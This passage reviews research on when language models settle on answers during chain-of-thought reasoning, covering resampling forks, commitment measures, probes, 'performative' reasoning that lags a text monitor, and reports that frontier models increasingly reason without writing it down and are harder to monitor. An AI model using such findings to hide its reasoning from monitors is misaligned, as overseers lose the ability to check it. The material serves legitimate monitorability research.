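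| Task | What the model has to do | Replies with a change point |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Solve a simple yes-or-no puzzle | 0% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| AQuA | Solve a multiple-choice maths problem | 30% |
| GSM8k | Solve an open-ended maths problem | 27% |
| MMLU | Answer a multiple-choice knowledge question | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Answer a question that combines several facts | 32% |
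| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% |

In most replies without a change point, one answer was highly likely from beginning to end. Early predictions should work best for these replies.

The clearest fork came in a HotpotQA question about a film actress. For the first 33 tokens, the likeliest final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model had to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972, and it wrote *Mia*, for Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. The distribution of final answers immediately concentrated on Mia Sara. Continuations with *Robin* at token 34 led to quite different final answers. The model's confidence would have measured about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last.

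Some forks came at tokens that seem to carry no meaning. In one maths problem, the favoured answer depended on whether the model followed the words "weekly consumption" with an opening bracket or with *by*. In a physics question, the fork came at the first digit of the result, where *9* had a probability of 54% and *8* had 29%. The model wrote 9.8, although its equation gave 8.9.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people differ from language models in this respect. A speaker who says that Billy woke up in a "hole" when they meant "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to match, but a language model might. They think people usually have some intention before they speak, while models may decide what to say as they go. The examples support the claim about models for the replies that fork, but not for the many replies in which the answer never moved.

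These measurements differ from p_t in two ways. First, the base paths were typically greedy. A path that always takes the most likely token can drift steadily towards one answer, because p_t has no trend only when averaged over all the tokens the sampler might draw. Second, the researchers weighted each sampled continuation by its probability. Sampling already produces likely continuations more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice and lets a few of them dominate the estimate.

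They also estimated the chance that a reply finishes without the sampler drawing a token that sharply shifts the distribution. The averages ranged from 13% to 33% across the seven tasks, and even CoinFlip, which had no change points, averaged only 20%. Because each comparison used so few effective samples, some of the apparent shifts could be noise, and the result may overstate how often sharp shifts occur.

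The method also uses a lot of compute, about a million tokens for each reply. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) later applied it to the much longer chains of thought that reasoning models write, analyzing sentences instead of tokens to find which steps most affect the final answer. A sentence is important if the outcome probability p_t just after it differs a lot from p_t just before it. Working with sentences greatly reduces the number of places to resample, but each one still requires many full continuations.

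### Measuring stabilisation without resampling

Zhang and colleagues avoid resampling by tracking the current answer with the log ratio described earlier,

δ = S(yes) − S(no),

where S(yes) and S(no) are the log probabilities of the two answers. They define the commitment time as the first token at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and doesn't change sides again before the answer appears. The *lead* is the number of tokens from then until the answer.

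In most of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3-4B filled in a five-line template to determine whether the sum of four numbers was even. The lead averaged 17 to 20 tokens in three versions of this task, and 31 tokens in a fourth task, which was to determine whether one sum was larger than another. The lead was positive even on eight questions that the model got wrong, so δ follows the model's eventual answer rather than the correct one. When they repeated the experiment with stricter control of the format, the average leads shrank to between 3.5 and 13.7 tokens.

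The template may explain much of the lead in the parity tasks. Its third line gives the total, its fourth labels the total "even" or "odd", and its fifth gives the verdict, the only line that counts as the answer. A lead of three or four tokens is about the distance from the word "even" to the word "yes". The median lead in the basic version was 10 tokens, which is roughly the distance back to the total, whose last digit determines the answer. So the model's preference may have stabilised only after it had written everything it needed to answer.

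The definition also requires hindsight, because it depends on the final answer and on whether δ changes sign later. In the basic version of the task, δ changed sign about four times per reply. To test whether commitment could be recognised as it happened, the researchers tried a simple rule that stops as soon as δ is at least 2 in either direction and has kept the same sign for three tokens. In the three parity tasks, the preferred answer at that point matched the final one only 51% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. In the comparison task, it matched 95% of the time.

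This failure shows how far the current answer can be from p_t. If δ gave an accurate outcome probability, stopping as soon as it reached 2 (a probability of 0.88) would predict the answer correctly at least 88% of the time. In the stricter experiment, the researchers tuned rules that also require a fixed share of the reply, between 35% and 75%, to have passed, and these rules predicted the answer correctly 90% to 100% of the time.

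The researchers also tried to change δ by steering. δ was typically about 2.6 away from zero, and their strongest intervention moved it by only 0.115 on average. The intervention reversed the preferred answer in 1.6% of cases and changed none of the final answers in a small test. Yet a simple probe could read δ from the model's activations very accurately, so this is another case in which researchers could predict an answer from the model's state but couldn't control it.

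### Easy and hard questions

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the current answer much more broadly. The researchers sampled one chain of thought per question at temperature 0.6 and forced an answer after every sentence. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change.

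Those figures match the results after smoothing, which ignores a change unless the new answer lasts for several sentences. The table shows the unsmoothed percentage of replies in which the forced answer never changed from the one given before any reasoning.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a tool | 97.7 | 87.3 |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | 58.6 | 56.1 |
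| Write a search query | 53.5 | 74.7 |
| Solve a maths problem | 19.4 | 9.9 |

The 32% average therefore combines two very different results. The choice of tool hardly ever changed during the reasoning. The models had to choose exactly one tool, however, so this result concerns which tool to call, not whether to call one. On maths problems, the answer changed at least once in four out of five replies for Qwen3-4B and nine out of ten for GPT-OSS-20B.

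Results on harder benchmarks fell in between. The answer never changed on 27% of problems from AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition), 36% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, and 39% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The model got only 5% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions right, so an answer that never changes may be a wrong guess that the model fails to improve on.

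Stopping Qwen3-4B before it began reasoning lowered its accuracy by about 60 percentage points on maths problems and 15 points on multiple-choice questions. So on maths, the current answer usually starts out wrong and moves predictably towards the right one, as in the multiplication example.

"Decide" in the paper's title means that the current answer has stopped changing in one reply. As with Zhang and colleagues' definition, nobody can identify the last change until the reasoning is over. Datta and colleagues also followed only one chain of thought per question, so another continuation from the same point might have changed the answer again. To show that the outcome had settled, they would need to sample several continuations from just after the last change and find that the answer stayed the same in nearly all of them.

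The reasoning after that point may also check the outcome rather than just explain it. Adding up a bill a second time is a check even if the total comes out the same, because the second count could have exposed a mistake.

The researchers partly addressed the problem of hindsight by training a probe to predict during the reasoning whether the current answer would match the final one. On multiple-choice questions, stopping when the probe was confident saved 483 tokens per question, over a third of the reasoning, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. On maths problems, saving 836 tokens lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but saving about 1,180 lowered it by 20.5. So the model's activations partly predict whether more reasoning will change the answer.

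In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared MMLU-Redux, where many questions mainly require recall, with the harder GPQA-Diamond. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer by using a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by asking another model, the monitor, whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

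On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. The researchers call such reasoning performative, because the text reads as if the model were still working on a question whose answer they could already predict. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

To measure the difference, they compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved during the reasoning. A gap near zero means both improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so its reasoning looked partly performative even on the hard questions.

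The probe and forced answering measure different things, although the paper treats both as evidence of what the model believes. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe to predict the final answer from part of the reasoning, so its output estimates p_t. Forced answering shows the model's current answer. In smaller models, the probe's predictions improved during the reasoning while the forced answers hardly did. The researchers suspect that the forced-answer prompt was too unlike the text these models normally write. Whatever the reason, the answer a model gives when interrupted can be a poor predictor of its final answer.

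Unlike the linear probes in most studies of the prompt-final state, their probe combined activations from every token so far, because a linear probe on a single token performed near chance. When a probe can draw on all the text so far, its success doesn't show that any one state contained the answer.

Reasoning sometimes overturned a confident forecast. One question asked what a print statement does in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at first pointed to an answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90% as the reasoning went through the options. Then the reasoning turned to how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the forecast switched. The bound on p_t allows for such cases, since even a perfectly accurate 90% forecast fails one time in ten.

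Boppana and colleagues also looked at reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations in the model's written reasoning. These were less than half as common in replies where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045 in other replies), so they tend to occur where the outcome is uncertain. But they didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's forecast. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations tended to follow such changes, while for GPT-OSS 120B they tended to come first.

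### Agents that settle across runs

An agent that searches for information can settle on one interpretation early and then read all later evidence in light of it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B. The agent answered 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each at temperature 0.5, repeating a cycle of a thought, an action such as a search, and the result of that action.

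The researchers compared the agent's activations at the end of its fourth step across the ten runs of each question. They call a high similarity *representational commitment*. When similarity was higher, the number of steps tended to vary less between runs (a correlation of −0.35). Two other models showed the same pattern, and on a second set of questions the correlation for Llama was −0.83.

In June 2026, the abstract of *When Agents Commit Too Soon* presented this similarity as a way to tell whether an agent has settled. A later version is more cautious, because runs of the same question often retrieve the same documents. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted uniform behaviour better than the activations did (a correlation of −0.63), and once the researchers controlled for it, the activations added nothing significant. The link also appeared only on easy questions (−0.57, compared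 with −0.02 on hard ones). Similarity did not indicate whether the agent was right either, since it was about the same for questions the agent consistently got wrong as for those it got right.

A more basic problem with using similarity as a sign of commitment is that every run has exactly the same state at the end of the prompt, so the similarity is perfect even if the outcome is not yet settled. The problem also appeared in an experiment by Mehta and Datta, who inserted either an instruction to commit to a strategy or a neutral passage of the same length before the fourth step. The neutral passage raised the similarity from 0.922 to 0.979 because all runs now shared more text, but the agent's behaviour became slightly more variable. The instruction to commit raised the similarity to 0.995 and made behaviour 28% less variable than the neutral passage did, with no gain in accuracy.

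Commitment in this study therefore means that different runs have become alike. To show that an agent has settled too early, researchers would need to give it evidence against its interpretation and see whether it ignores that evidence. Mehta and Datta point out that they never observed this in their experiments. They suggest a related test in which every run receives the same documents, so only the reasoning can vary.

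### Reasoning that models don't write down

Most of these measurements come from small or older models, and the newest ones depend less on written reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A month earlier, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. Their paper is called *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*

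If a model can work out an answer within its forward passes, it has less to work out in its chain of thought. We would expect its current answer at the end of the prompt to match its eventual answer more often, and on harder questions. Boppana and colleagues found a trend of this kind among models related to DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU-Redux, their probes could predict the largest model's final answer soon after it began to reason. For the smallest model, the probes started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

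That doesn't mean everything will be settled by the end of the prompt. A model can also do unwritten reasoning mid-reply, while writing tokens that have little to do with the problem. An outcome might then settle at a point where the text shows no sign of it, and researchers would need resampling or forced answers to find that point. New models also get harder tasks, and a task that takes days of work and hundreds of tool calls leaves far more room for chance and new information than a multiple-choice question.
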